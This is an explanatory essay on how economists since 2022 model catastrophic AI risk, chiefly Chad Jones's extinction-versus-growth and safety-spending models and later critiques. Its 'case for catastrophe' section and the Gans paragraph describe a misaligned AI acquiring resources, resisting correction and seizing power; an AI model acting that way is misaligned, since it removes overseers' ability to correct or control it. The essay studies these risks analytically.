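# How economists' views on catastrophic AI risk have changed since 2022

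## What were economists asked to believe about AI, and where did they stand in 2022?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes mass death or a permanent loss of human control, either because people misuse it or because of what the systems do themselves. Existential risk is the part of that risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects. Computer scientists and philosophers have argued about both for decades. But when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economic research on AI was about jobs, wages and growth, and only a handful of economists had written about catastrophic risk.

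Since then, economists have divided. Chad Jones of Stanford has modelled extinction as a risk to weigh against growth. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has organised colleagues to work on the prospect of very powerful AI. Tyler Cowen of George Mason University expects rapid progress but rejects the arguments that AI will lead to catastrophe. Daron Acemoglu of MIT has changed his views only on jobs and growth.

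### Three claims that often travel together

People who warned economists about AI usually made three claims at once: that AI will become very powerful, that it will disrupt work and growth, and that it could cause a catastrophe. The terms for very powerful AI are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches people at nearly all cognitive work, and superintelligence, which far exceeds them at it. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe is informally called their p(doom).

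Cowen accepts claims about AI's power but rejects predictions of doom. Acemoglu, who has spent years tracing wage inequality to automation, is concerned about disruption. He sees the dangers of AI in that inequality and in politics rather than in machines that escape control.

Still, the claims are not independent. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) pointed out that AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same futures where it raises living standards most. An economist who thinks AI will stay weak therefore has little reason to expect catastrophe, except from misuse. One who expects superintelligence still needs a separate reason to expect catastrophe.

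### The case for catastrophe

The usual argument starts with a company building a system that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work, including the design of further AI. Its engineers do not specify its goals directly but train it, adjusting it until its behaviour scores well. A system can score well in training while pursuing something its makers did not intend, and researchers call such a system misaligned. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and no one able to switch the machine off, so a sufficiently capable misaligned system would tend to acquire those things and resist correction. People who had by then handed it much of their economy might be unable to take back control. The system would not need to be malicious, since human death or helplessness would be a side effect of pursuing its goal. Catastrophe could also come from misuse, if an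 obedient system helped a government or a small group design a pathogen or seize power. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) added that economic growth could continue in such a world without any humans in it.

That remark partly explains why hardly any economists before 2022 had combined their models of extinction with their models of how very powerful machines would affect growth.

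### Growth models with machine-made ideas

In September 2017 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main American network of academic economists, held its first conference on the economics of AI in Toronto. According to a description of the resulting volume, there was little economics research on the topic, and what existed drew on older technologies such as factory robots (quoted in the bibliographic record for the chapter by Aghion, Jones and Jones (2020), *Artificial intelligence and economic growth*).

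That chapter went furthest. (One of its two Joneses is Chad Jones.) In standard growth theory, living standards rise because researchers find new ideas, so the supply of researchers limits the pace. Aghion and colleagues asked what happens if machines do the research. Write $A$ for the stock of ideas. In the simplest version of their model, with research fully automated, it grows according to

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1+\varphi}$$

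where $\varphi$ measures whether past discoveries make the next one easier (positive) or harder (negative). If $\varphi$ is positive, each advance speeds up the next so strongly that $A$ passes every finite value before the date $t^* = 1/(\varphi A_0^{\varphi})$, where $A_0$ is the starting stock. Start at $A_0 = 1$ with $\varphi = 0.5$ and the explosion arrives after two periods. The 2020 introduction to *Economic growth under transformative AI* is sensible about such results: physics rules out infinite output, so the live possibility is a path that looks like this for a while, until land or energy runs short.

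Aghion and colleagues also showed that this kind of singularity does not need full automation. Jones later wrote in the margin of his online copy that a step in that proof was wrong, that Philip Trammell had supplied a correct one, and that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro had produced an elegant one.

Aghion and colleagues' objections to the explosion were all about bottlenecks. Some essential task might be hard to automate. Ideas might get harder to find, and greater intelligence would not change which ideas there are to find. Or output might depend on physical processes that more thinking cannot improve much. They observed that computers have become about $10^{11}$ times faster since the Second World War, yet economic growth has not accelerated. They discussed superintelligence by name, but the harms they considered alongside it were weaker incentives for human inventors and a widening gap between rich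 countries and those that could not afford the machines. Their analysis of singularities did not include extinction.

William Nordhaus of Yale, who won the Nobel prize for his work on the economics of climate change, used economic data to test whether a singularity was approaching. His mechanism requires only that computers can replace workers easily enough for adding computers to raise output even when the number of workers stays fixed, so it doesn't depend on self-improving machines. The blog post *Failed Singularity Model* by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason, describes one simulation in which technology makes capital 10% more productive every year and growth accelerates even though the rate of innovation stays constant. Nordhaus derived six predictions about how economic statistics should change as a singularity approaches. By Hanson's account, the best estimates contradicted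 four of them. For example, productivity growth should have been speeding up, but it was slowing. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* summarizes the published version, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021), as finding that there would be no singularity before 2100.

Nordhaus's indicators were a good way to test whether growth was about to take off, but they are less useful for judging the risk of catastrophe. A dangerous system could exist in a laboratory before it affected national productivity, and the indicators would not register it.

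In the first version of their survey, from 2020, Trammell and Korinek put the scattered models into one framework and examined what each implied for output growth, wages and the labour share, the fraction of output paid to workers. They found faster growth, and sometimes explosive growth, across a wide range of standard assumptions. Some scenarios are bleak for workers. In a 2001 model of Hanson's, machines substitute perfectly for people while land stays scarce, and wages fall toward zero. Taken literally, that would be a calamity for anyone who owns nothing but their labour. The survey's table lists it as an outcome for wages, and the model's population does not fall.

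### Models with extinction in them

A smaller literature did consider the possibility that everyone dies. In 2016 Jones wrote about new technologies that bring both growth and dangers, such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. He argued that as people grow richer, it may be best to slow growth or to steer research towards saving lives. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck had worked out how to value avoiding catastrophes in general.

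The paper closest to the later debate was *Existential risk and growth* (2020), by Aschenbrenner, then a student. It models a society whose risk of destruction rises with its total consumption and falls with its spending on safety. Poor societies spend little on safety because they need the consumption more, but they spend more as they get richer. Under moderate assumptions, the risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Aschenbrenner suggested that we may live near the peak, in what he called a "time of perils".

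Aschenbrenner concluded that faster growth raises the risk at first but improves humanity's chances in the long run. This is easiest to see if danger depends only on how rich a society is. Doubling the speed of growth then brings the dangerous stage sooner but halves the number of years spent in it, and stalling halfway is the worst option. The posted abstract of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* includes an exception. If risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and safety research runs into sharply diminishing returns, catastrophe may be impossible to avert at any speed of growth. Aschenbrenner later reworked the model with Trammell.

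This model included extinction but barely featured AI. Trammell and Korinek observed that Aschenbrenner, like Martin and Pindyck, listed AI as one of several examples to motivate a general theory. That limits how far the model's conclusions apply to AI. If the danger comes from one particular technology, and that technology also drives growth, hurrying through the dangerous period is no longer clearly safer.

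### Two economists who took on the AI argument itself

Hanson had done so as early as 2008, when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky on his own blog, *Overcoming Bias*. Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who became the best-known advocate of the case for doom, thought a single system could improve itself so fast that it would overtake the rest of the world combined. Hanson drew largely on the economics of growth in his reply. He argued that innovation comes from many small improvements that spread between firms, so no one project was likely to get that far ahead. The debate bore directly on the risk of human extinction, but neither man offered a formal model of it. Hanson has continued to argue the point since ChatGPT was released.

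Joshua Gans of the University of Toronto modelled an AI catastrophe in a 2018 working paper, *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He started from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns every available resource, including people, into paperclips. Gans asked how the machine would get the power to do that. If it must first create another AI that specialises in acquiring power, it faces the same problem that humans face with it, which is that the new system might not serve its goals. A machine clever enough to see this might hold back. Gans gave conditions under which the disaster happens and conditions under which it does not. The machine's restraint depends on its needing a separate system, and disappears if it can make itself more capable while keeping its goals.

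### Why so few others joined in

In October 2023, Trammell and Korinek wrote that treatments of existential risk from AI "appear to be absent from the economics literature", apart from two 2023 papers, one by Jones and one by Acemoglu and Todd Lensman. Given Gans's paper, "absent" is slightly too strong.

They argued that economists had not exactly chosen to ignore the subject, since existing models of production and growth contain no obvious mechanism by which faster automation endangers anybody. This is true, and concepts such as capital and labour do leave little room for a machine with aims of its own. But it cannot be the full explanation, because Aschenbrenner had not needed a mechanism either. He assumed a relation between consumption and risk and worked out the consequences, which anyone could have done for AI in 2020.

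Economists' research habits probably mattered more. The same survey attributed the neglect of explosive growth to "a widespread norm" of studying only scenarios in which long-run growth stays roughly constant, as it has in rich countries for two centuries. Aghion and colleagues gave a good reason for staying close to the past, which was that treating AI as the latest stage of automation let them use historical experience to constrain their models. The Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a change in growth, but human extinction has no precedent from which to estimate its probability. Jones needed a yearly probability of extinction, so he tried 1% and 2%, and admitted that the values were "completely made up".

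Economists also remembered false alarms. In 1960 Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and future Nobel laureate in economics, wrongly predicted that machines would soon be able to replace all human labour. The 2020 introduction to *Economic growth under transformative AI* cites this failure as a sign of how uncertain the timing is, and says this uncertainty is why most studies had kept to the "most immediate, moderate, and likely impacts". Even recently, *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* found that much of the field still treated AI as a topic in labour economics.

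Another possible explanation is that journals gave little reward for work on extinction, but this is conjecture. It is plausible for a young economist who needed publications. But Nordhaus published his singularity paper in one of the American Economic Association's journals, which suggests that editors would at least tolerate outlandish ideas from someone of his standing. Funding for the subject has appeared since. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) thanked Poland's National Science Centre for a grant. The grant's title is a question about whether AGI will bring "Extinction or Cornucopia".

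### Four tools the later arguments use

When economists did turn to catastrophe they reached for equipment they already owned. The social planner is an imaginary decision-maker who chooses what is best for everyone. In Jones's September 2023 draft the planner maximises

$$U = \int_0^\infty e^{-\rho t} N_t\, u(c_t)\, dt$$

which adds up, over all future time, the number of people alive ($N_t$) multiplied by the well-being $u$ that each gets from consumption $c_t$. The factor $e^{-\rho t}$ gives later years less weight, and $\rho$ sets how much less. No such planner exists. Trammell and Korinek described AI safety as a global public good, one that benefits everybody whether or not they paid for it, and firms in competition usually supply too little of those.

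The curvature of utility, which economists write as $\gamma$, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At consumption $c$, an extra dollar is worth $c^{-\gamma}$ in well-being, so when a person's consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much to them if $\gamma$ is 1, a quarter as much if it is 2, and an eighth as much if it is 3. If $\gamma$ is above 1, no amount of consumption can raise a year's well-being past a fixed level.

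The value of a statistical life is calculated from what people will pay to avoid small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death. Jones used a figure of about 10 million dollars for an American aged 40. Spread over 40 remaining years, that comes to 250,000 dollars a year, roughly six times what the average American consumes.

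The last is the hazard rate, the probability that the catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. With a constant rate $\delta$, the chance of surviving $T$ years is $e^{-\delta T}$, so a hazard of 1% a year leaves a 67% chance of surviving 40 years, and 2% a year leaves 45%.

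## How did Chad Jones turn extinction into a cost to weigh against growth?

By early 2023 Jones had written about dangerous technologies in his 2016 article and about ideas produced by machines in his chapter with Aghion. In "The A.I. Dilemma" he combined the two subjects and asked how large a chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for the growth AI might bring.

Jones presented the work on 26 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, in an online lecture series run by the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier. The event page, Markus' Academy's *Chad Jones on The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), already lists two models and the result that drew the most attention, in which a planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Jones circulated a draft in September and an NBER working paper in November. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the article, Jones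 (2024), *The AI Dilemma*, in December 2024.

### What prompted the paper

Jones opened the working paper by noting that generative models had improved much faster than people expected a few years earlier, and that researchers at OpenAI and Google were warning that a machine smarter than humans might leave humanity behind or wipe it out. In a later talk, transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he noted that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had all gone into AI thinking that it might matter more than electricity and might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. He reasoned that if they took the danger seriously, everyone else should too. He made the same point in a podcast interview that McDowell (2026) wrote up for Stanford's business school.

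This is an argument from authority. Jones describes both misuse and loss of control, but he doesn't make his own estimate of how likely they are.

Jones was also curious. According to *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, a May 2024 article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, he began with back-of-the-envelope arithmetic, and the answer surprised him. He calls his subject the Oppenheimer question. Before the first atomic bomb test, physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they calculated that the chance was very small. Jones wanted to know how small such a chance must be for the risk to be worth taking.

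Until the autumn of 2024, Jones told the San Francisco Fed audience, he tried ChatGPT about once a month, and the best thing he had got from it was a birthday card for his mother-in-law. Then OpenAI's reasoning model o1 Pro correctly solved in five minutes a growth problem that had just taken him a couple of hours, and he realised that the technology was moving faster than he had thought. He had already presented, revised and circulated "The A.I. Dilemma" by then, but he connects that moment with his next paper, on how much to spend on reducing the risk.

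### When to switch the machine off

Suppose consumption per person grows at a rate $g$ while people use an advanced AI, and each year of use carries a probability $\delta$ of killing everyone. If consumption starts at $c_0$, then $T$ years of use raise it to $c_0 e^{gT}$, and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$. A social planner chooses $T$.

To keep the algebra short, Jones makes all of this happen at once. The planner picks $T$, humanity either dies or survives, and the survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. With $N$ people, a discount rate $\rho$, and death counted as zero, expected welfare is

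$$EU = e^{-\delta T}\cdot\frac{N}{\rho}\cdot u\!\left(c_0 e^{gT}\right)$$

Both $N$ and $\rho$ multiply the whole expression, so neither affects the best choice of $T$. The planner stops at the same time regardless of population size.

Now consider running the machine slightly longer. Per year of extra use, the planner loses a fraction $\delta$ of everything, which costs $\delta u(c)$. Consumption rises by a fraction $g$, and that is worth $g\,c\,u'(c)$, where $u'(c)$ is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner stops when the two are equal, and rearranging gives

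$$v(c) \equiv \frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side, $v$, is the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption, which is about 6 for an average American. The right side is the growth AI would bring, $g$, divided by the extinction risk, $\delta$. As people get richer, $v$ rises, and once it reaches $g/\delta$ the growth is no longer worth the risk.

For his main example Jones takes $g = 10\%$, five times the American growth rate of the past 150 years, and $\delta = 1\%$. The ratio is then 10, so the planner keeps going until the value of a life-year has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the utility function, and Jones uses a standard one:

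$$u(c) = \bar{u} + \frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}$$

or $\bar{u} + \log c$ when the curvature $\gamma$ is exactly 1. The constant $\bar{u}$ makes being alive better than being dead. Jones sets today's consumption to 1 and picks whatever $\bar{u}$ makes the starting value of a life-year equal to 6.

With logarithmic utility, $v(c) = 6 + \log c$. Getting to 10 requires $\log c = 4$, which means consumption $e^4 \approx 54.6$ times today's. At 10% a year that takes 40 years. The chance of surviving them is $e^{-0.4} \approx 0.67$, so the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. (American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870.)

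With $\gamma = 2$, $v(c) = 7c - 1$, so $c$ only has to reach $11/7 \approx 1.57$. That 57% gain takes 4.5 years and carries a 4.4% chance of extinction. With $\gamma = 3$, the planner stops after 2.4 years, with consumption up 27% and a total extinction risk of about 2%. All these results match the table in the working paper, which rounds the 4.4% to 4%.

If the hazard is 2% a year, the ratio falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner never switches the machine on, whatever $\gamma$ is. The cutoff is a hazard of $10\%/6$, or roughly 1.7% a year, which happens to lie between Jones's two invented hazards.

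### Why curvature does so much

Jones fixes today's value of a life-year at 6 in every version, so $\gamma$ affects how soon to stop using AI but not whether to start. Under log utility, consumption must multiply by about 2.7 to add one unit to $v$. Under $\gamma = 2$, a modest increase in consumption is enough to add that unit, because $v$ rises roughly in proportion to consumption.

The same result appears in levels of well-being. Under log utility, well-being is 6 today and would rise to 10 with the 55-fold increase in consumption. Multiplying by the 67% chance of survival gives an expected value of 6.7, which is higher than today's 6. Under $\gamma = 2$, well-being is $7 - 1/c$, so it is again 6 today but can't exceed 7 however much consumption grows. The same 55-fold increase would raise it to 6.98, and a one-in-three chance of death would lower the expected value to 4.7.

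Even the planner with log utility loses little by being more careful. Stopping after 20 years instead of the optimal 40 cuts the chance of extinction to 18%, and expected well-being is still 6.55, so the planner keeps more than three quarters of the gain.

The log version also has the odd result that a safer machine makes human extinction more likely, because the planner runs it for so much longer. Halving the hazard to 0.5% a year raises $g/\delta$ to 20, so $\log c$ must rise by 14 and the planner runs the machine for 140 years. The total chance of extinction over that time is 50%. With $\gamma = 2$, halving the hazard lengthens the run to 11 years and raises the total risk only slightly, from 4.4% to about 5%.

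The value of $\gamma$ therefore matters a good deal. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, harsimony (2024), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, puts measured values at around 1.5. Jones's formula then gives $v(c) = 8\sqrt{c} - 2$, which reaches 10 when consumption is 2.25 times today's, after about eight years and with a total risk of about 8%. That risk is far below one in three, but nearly double the risk for $\gamma = 2$.

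Jones told the San Francisco Fed audience that he realized he does not have log utility when he saw the one-in-three answer, because there was no way he would take that gamble. That's a reasonable way to learn about one's preferences. But he chose his preferred utility function partly because he disliked the gamble, so a cautious result from that function is weak support for caution.

A model with a single planner also leaves out differences in how much people consume. With $\gamma = 2$, somebody living on half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their consumption and would start using AI at any hazard below 4% a year. Somebody living on twice the average values it at 13 times their consumption and would refuse any hazard above about 0.8%. Jones concluded that, in general, poor people and poor countries have more reason to accept the risk. He was also uneasy about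 who decides, telling SIEPR that the entrepreneurs designing these systems may be much more tolerant of risk than the average person.

### Infinite wealth and longer lives

The second model drops the yearly hazard. Here the planner makes a single decision, to adopt AI or never to have it, and $\delta$ now stands for a one-time probability that adoption kills everyone. If humanity survives, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year for good, and the death rate may fall as well. Write $U_0$ for welfare without AI and $U_{AI}$ for welfare with it. The planner adopts if $(1-\delta)U_{AI}$ exceeds $U_0$, so the largest acceptable risk is

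$$\delta^* = 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_{AI}}$$

This means Jones doesn't have to guess the risk, but anyone who wants to use the answer still does, since a cut-off of 5% is no help without some idea of whether the real figure is 0.1% or 20%. Both models take the danger as an input. They don't represent how it could arise, whether from a misaligned machine, a pathogen or a laboratory, so they can't show whether it is real.

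Jones assumes that 1% of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years, and that the planner's discount rate less the birth rate is another 1%, so each year counts for 2% less than the one before. In the case where $\gamma = 2$, welfare per person without AI is $7/0.02 - 1/(0.02+0.02) = 325$. With growth of 10%, it is $7/0.02 - 1/(0.02+0.10) \approx 341.7$. The cut-off is $1 - 325/341.7$, or 4.9%.

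Now suppose AI delivers a singularity and everyone has infinite consumption at once. The second term vanishes and welfare becomes 350. The cut-off rises only to 7.1%, because an infinitely rich person has a well-being of 7, compared with 6 for today's average American, and ordinary growth would have closed some of that gap anyway. If $\gamma$ is 1 or less, well-being has no ceiling, and the planner will accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones found that unappealing, and he noted that much of economics already assumes a $\gamma$ above 1.

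Jones's assumption of a ceiling is debatable. In *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a forum post that extends the model, Tom Houlden relays Philip Trammell's objection that new inventions may raise the ceiling. A thousand years ago, even an infinitely rich person could not have bought today's medicines and electronics. If AI raised the ceiling, growth would be worth more than Jones's bounded functions allow.

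The picture changes again when AI also improves medicine. Jones supposed that the AI capable of 10% growth would halve the death rate, to 0.5% a year, and so double life expectancy to 200 years. Each future year then counts for 1.5% less than the last instead of 2%, and welfare in the $\gamma = 2$ case jumps to about 458. The planner now accepts a 29% chance of killing everyone. The working paper gives these cut-offs:

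| Curvature $\gamma$ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

Jones explains the jump by saying that longer lives and extinction risk are in the same units. Extra consumption adds less and less utility as consumption rises, but extra years of life don't lose value in this way. A person choosing between dying of cancer and dying of AI cares mainly about the total chance of dying. Jones told the San Francisco Fed audience that he had thought he would accept perhaps a 0.5% risk of extinction, but that his preferences now seemed to imply accepting 25%.

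This depends on treating the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies. The two are the same for one person considering their own survival, but they differ for humanity because the first leaves survivors who can have children, remember things and rebuild. Jones conceded that many people feel this difference and that allowing for it could lower the cut-offs. The difference matters most in the two columns with a lower death rate, because the whole increase there comes from trading ordinary deaths against extinction.

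Some of the gain in those columns also comes from people who do not exist yet. Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so when fewer people die, the population grows half a percentage point faster every year afterward, and the planner counts everybody's well-being. He gave a second example to show that his argument doesn't depend on faster population growth. If the same number of people are born every year and AI doubles their lifespans, twice as many are alive at any time, and a planner who does not discount the future would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%. But that planner still adds up life-years across all generations. A 70-year-old deciding whether to take the gamble would want to know how many of the extra years they would get.

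### How much the future should count

People who worry about existential risk often argue that future generations deserve as much weight as the living. In the working paper, Jones found that giving the future more weight could make a planner either more or less willing to risk extinction. Without medical progress, it makes the planner more cautious, and the cut-off for acceptable risk falls to zero as discounting disappears, because even infinite wealth brings only a finite gain per year, while extinction forfeits an endless future.

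With medical progress, the result reverses. Jones lowered the discount rate so that each year counts for 0.55% less than the last without AI, and 0.05% less with it. The cut-off for a singularity then rises above 90%, even with $\gamma = 3$. Dividing by 0.05% instead of 0.55% makes the future eleven times as valuable, so the planner will accept a ten-in-eleven chance of losing it. A result that depends on dividing by a number so close to zero is fragile, and reading it as advice would be a mistake.

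Jones reworked this part, and the version that Houlden summarised in April 2024 has two discount rates, one that people apply to their own later years and one that the planner applies to future generations. If people discount their own lives at 1% a year, halving the death rate raises the value of a life by a third, and the planner will accept up to about a 25% chance of extinction to achieve it, however many generations the planner cares about. In the slides *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) summarises the published article and gives the same cut-off, adding that it holds even with a social discount rate of zero.

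His cut-offs for growth without medical gains also fell. In the working paper they were 4.9% for $\gamma = 2$ and 1.9% for $\gamma = 3$. At the San Francisco Fed he gave them as 2% and 0.5%, with 33% for log utility. In the published model, the acceptable risk of extinction is therefore noticeably lower when the gain is only wealth, but unchanged when the gain is longer lives.

### What happens when the assumptions change

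In Jones's simple model, the economy stops growing when the planner switches off the AI, so the planner must choose between AI and stagnation. Houlden changed the model so that the economy grows at 2% a year without AI, and growth and danger unfold over time instead of arriving together. With nearly logarithmic utility, 10% growth from AI and a 1% annual risk of extinction, the optimal time to use AI fell from 37 years to 15, which cuts the total risk from about 31% to 14%. Under at least one other combination of settings, a planner who would use AI in the simple model would not use it at all in Houlden's version.

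Both results make sense because, if ordinary growth would continue without AI, AI's benefit is only the additional growth, and extinction destroys a richer future. Houlden found that the change was much smaller when AI growth was very fast, since 2% a year then adds little. But Jones's one-in-three result uses 10% growth, and at that rate the assumption of stagnation without AI accounts for a large part of the risk that his planner accepts.

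A bigger omission is the possibility of making AI safer first. Jones acknowledged that if safety research can lower the risk, it may be best to wait until further work stops helping, and that calculations like his apply to whatever risk remains. To estimate the effect of waiting, Houlden assumed that AI would bring 30% growth at a hazard of 1% a year, and that a six-month pause would cut the hazard to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of his cases the pause lowered welfare slightly, because it postponed the growth and the planner discounts the future. It raised welfare only when utility had little curvature and either the discount rate was low or the hazard fell by the larger amount. In the best case, the pause raised the value of the entire future by about 3%.

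He then let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the hazard falling by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. At 10%, the hazard drops from 1% to 0.6% after five years and to 0.27% after thirteen. In his original table, even a pause with such rapid progress was worthwhile only for a planner with low curvature or a good deal of patience. In August 2025 he added a correction. His program had settled on choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall, and new code found worthwhile pauses that are missing from the table. He left the old table in place, so anyone who cites the post as evidence that pausing is rarely worthwhile is probably relying on a mistake.

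Even with the correction, the assumed speed of safety progress is as much a guess as Jones's hazard. Houlden himself doubted that waiting alone would make AI safer, and thought a pause would also need investment in safety research.

A different difficulty is that accounting for future people can raise the acceptable risk. harsimony thought it silly to assume AI would double lifespans and create infinite wealth but leave birth rates unchanged, and replaced Jones's death rate with a general rate of population growth. If AI raises that rate from 1% to 2% a year, the planner accepts a 52% chance of extinction, compared with 30% in the original version. As population growth approaches the discount rate, the acceptable risk approaches 100%. Counting digital minds as people would make this problem worse, since software can multiply much faster than families.

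harsimony's remedy was to give extra people diminishing value, just as Jones gives diminishing value to extra consumption. With a logarithmic function of population the acceptable risk came out at 36%, and with a more sharply curved one at 8%. The 36% is hard to interpret. In deriving the logarithmic version, harsimony set the starting population to one, on the ground that shifting a utility function changes nothing. But in this model zero means extinction, and the logarithm of one is also zero, so the shift gives today's population the same value as no population at all.

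The 8% makes more sense. At today's population, the sharply curved function gives almost no value to additional people, so the planner risks extinction only for higher consumption. The result is close to the 7% risk that Jones's planner with $\gamma = 2$ would accept for infinite wealth. Comparing the two answers shows how much of the tolerance for extinction risk comes from a total utilitarian's willingness to risk the people who exist for a chance of many more.

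Jones also lets his planner gamble only once, but developers release one system after another, and each could bring growth and cures along with some chance of disaster. harsimony pointed out that a society applying the same generous cut-off for acceptable risk every time would eventually destroy itself, and that the cut-off has to shrink over time if humanity is to have a lasting chance of survival. Three gambles, each with a 30% risk of extinction, would leave humanity with a 34% chance of survival.

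## How much did Jones think it worth spending to lower the risk, and who disagreed?

The planner in "The A.I. Dilemma" could either accept a fixed risk of extinction or give up the growth that came with it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and that spending can lower the risk, and asks how much society should spend. The two papers are compatible, because someone who would accept a 25% chance of extinction in return for a doubled lifespan would still pay a great deal to get the same lifespan at a risk of 5%.

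Jones wrote in the abstract of a draft he circulated in January 2025 that spending at least 1% of GDP a year was optimal in most of the scenarios he had tried. In March he softened the abstract to say that such spending "can be justified", but in the body of the paper he still called it desirable in most cases.

### From one life to 5% of GDP

American agencies that set safety rules value a statistical life at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than US GDP per head of about $85,000. The value can exceed a year's income because removing the risk protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40. If the danger lies within the next two decades, spreading the $100,000 over that period gives $5,000 a year, or a little over 5% of GDP.

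This approach counts only people who are already alive. Shulman and Thornley recommend it too, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, because they think democratic governments cannot set policy using one of the main arguments for longtermism, the view that gives great weight to future generations. That argument implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if people living now must make extreme sacrifices. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more than governments do.

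Jones used Covid-19 as his benchmark. The disease had a death rate of about 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back their activity to avoid it. He told the San Francisco Fed audience in September 2025 that he suspected the probability of a bad outcome from AI was higher than 0.3%, yet nobody was spending anything like 4% of GDP on it. He concedes that 4% may not have been the right amount. An earlier paper he wrote with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow put the death rate at 0.44% and found that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic. The comparison shows that a society will make large sacrifices to avoid a small risk of death. Unlike with AI, though, people in 2020 could see the deaths, and staying at home had an obvious effect on their own chances.

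### How the model works

Suppose society spends an amount $x$ on safety for $T$ years, after which the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. The planner chooses $x$ to maximise

$$u(y-x) + \bigl(1-\delta(x)\bigr)\,\beta V$$

where $y$ is income, $V$ is the value of the rest of people's lives if they survive, and $\beta$ discounts it because it comes later. Spending more on safety means consuming less now in return for a better chance of having a future. Put in slightly different notation from his own, Jones's assumption about how spending lowers the risk is

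$$\delta(x) = \delta_0\left[(1-r) + r\,(1-k)^{Tx}\right]$$

with $x$ measured as a share of GDP. Here $\delta_0$ is the risk if nobody spends anything, $r$ is the share of it that money can remove at all, and $k$ is the fraction of that removable part that a full year's GDP would eliminate. In the main case $\delta_0$ is 1%, $r$ and $k$ are both one half, $T$ is ten years and the curvature of utility is 2. Half the risk therefore remains whatever anyone spends. A year's GDP removes half of the other half, a second year's GDP removes half of what is left, and so on.

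The best spending in this case comes out at 15.8% of GDP a year. Over ten years that adds up to about 1.6 years of GDP, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and brings the total down from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9 |
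| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| Future people count, in numbers equal to today's population | 29.5 |

More effective spending can lower the bill, as the 12.5% shows, because less money does the job.

Nobody knows the right values, so Jones also drew them at random ten million times. The risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100%, $k$ from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time available from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the draws. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

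A third of the original draws called for no spending at all. The planner pays nothing when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. In Jones's approximation, that happens when

$$k\,T \times W < 1$$

where $W$ is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case $W$ is 0.6, so the left side is 3. It falls below 1 if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is only a fifth as effective. An economist who thinks AI is nearly safe and a pessimist who thinks nothing will help would therefore agree on a safety budget of zero.

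### A problem with the ten-year period

The percentages in the table are hard to reconcile with Jones's initial calculation. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 a person. It would lower the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 a person if a life is valued at $10 million.

The March 2025 draft seems to mix two units. It measures the value of a life in years of consumption (about 120, after allowing for the decade that has passed) but treats the planner's income as covering the whole ten-year period, so the planner gets the benefit of ten years of safety spending but bears the cost of only one. Counting the cost in every year makes survival worth a tenth as much relative to that cost, so each ten-year result in the table applies to a risk ten times as large as the one listed. On that reading, 15.8% is the right answer for someone who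 puts the risk at 10%, and 8.3% for someone who puts it at 5%. At Jones's own 1%, the best amount is zero, because spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 a person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth only $25,000. Most of his random draws would also come out at zero.

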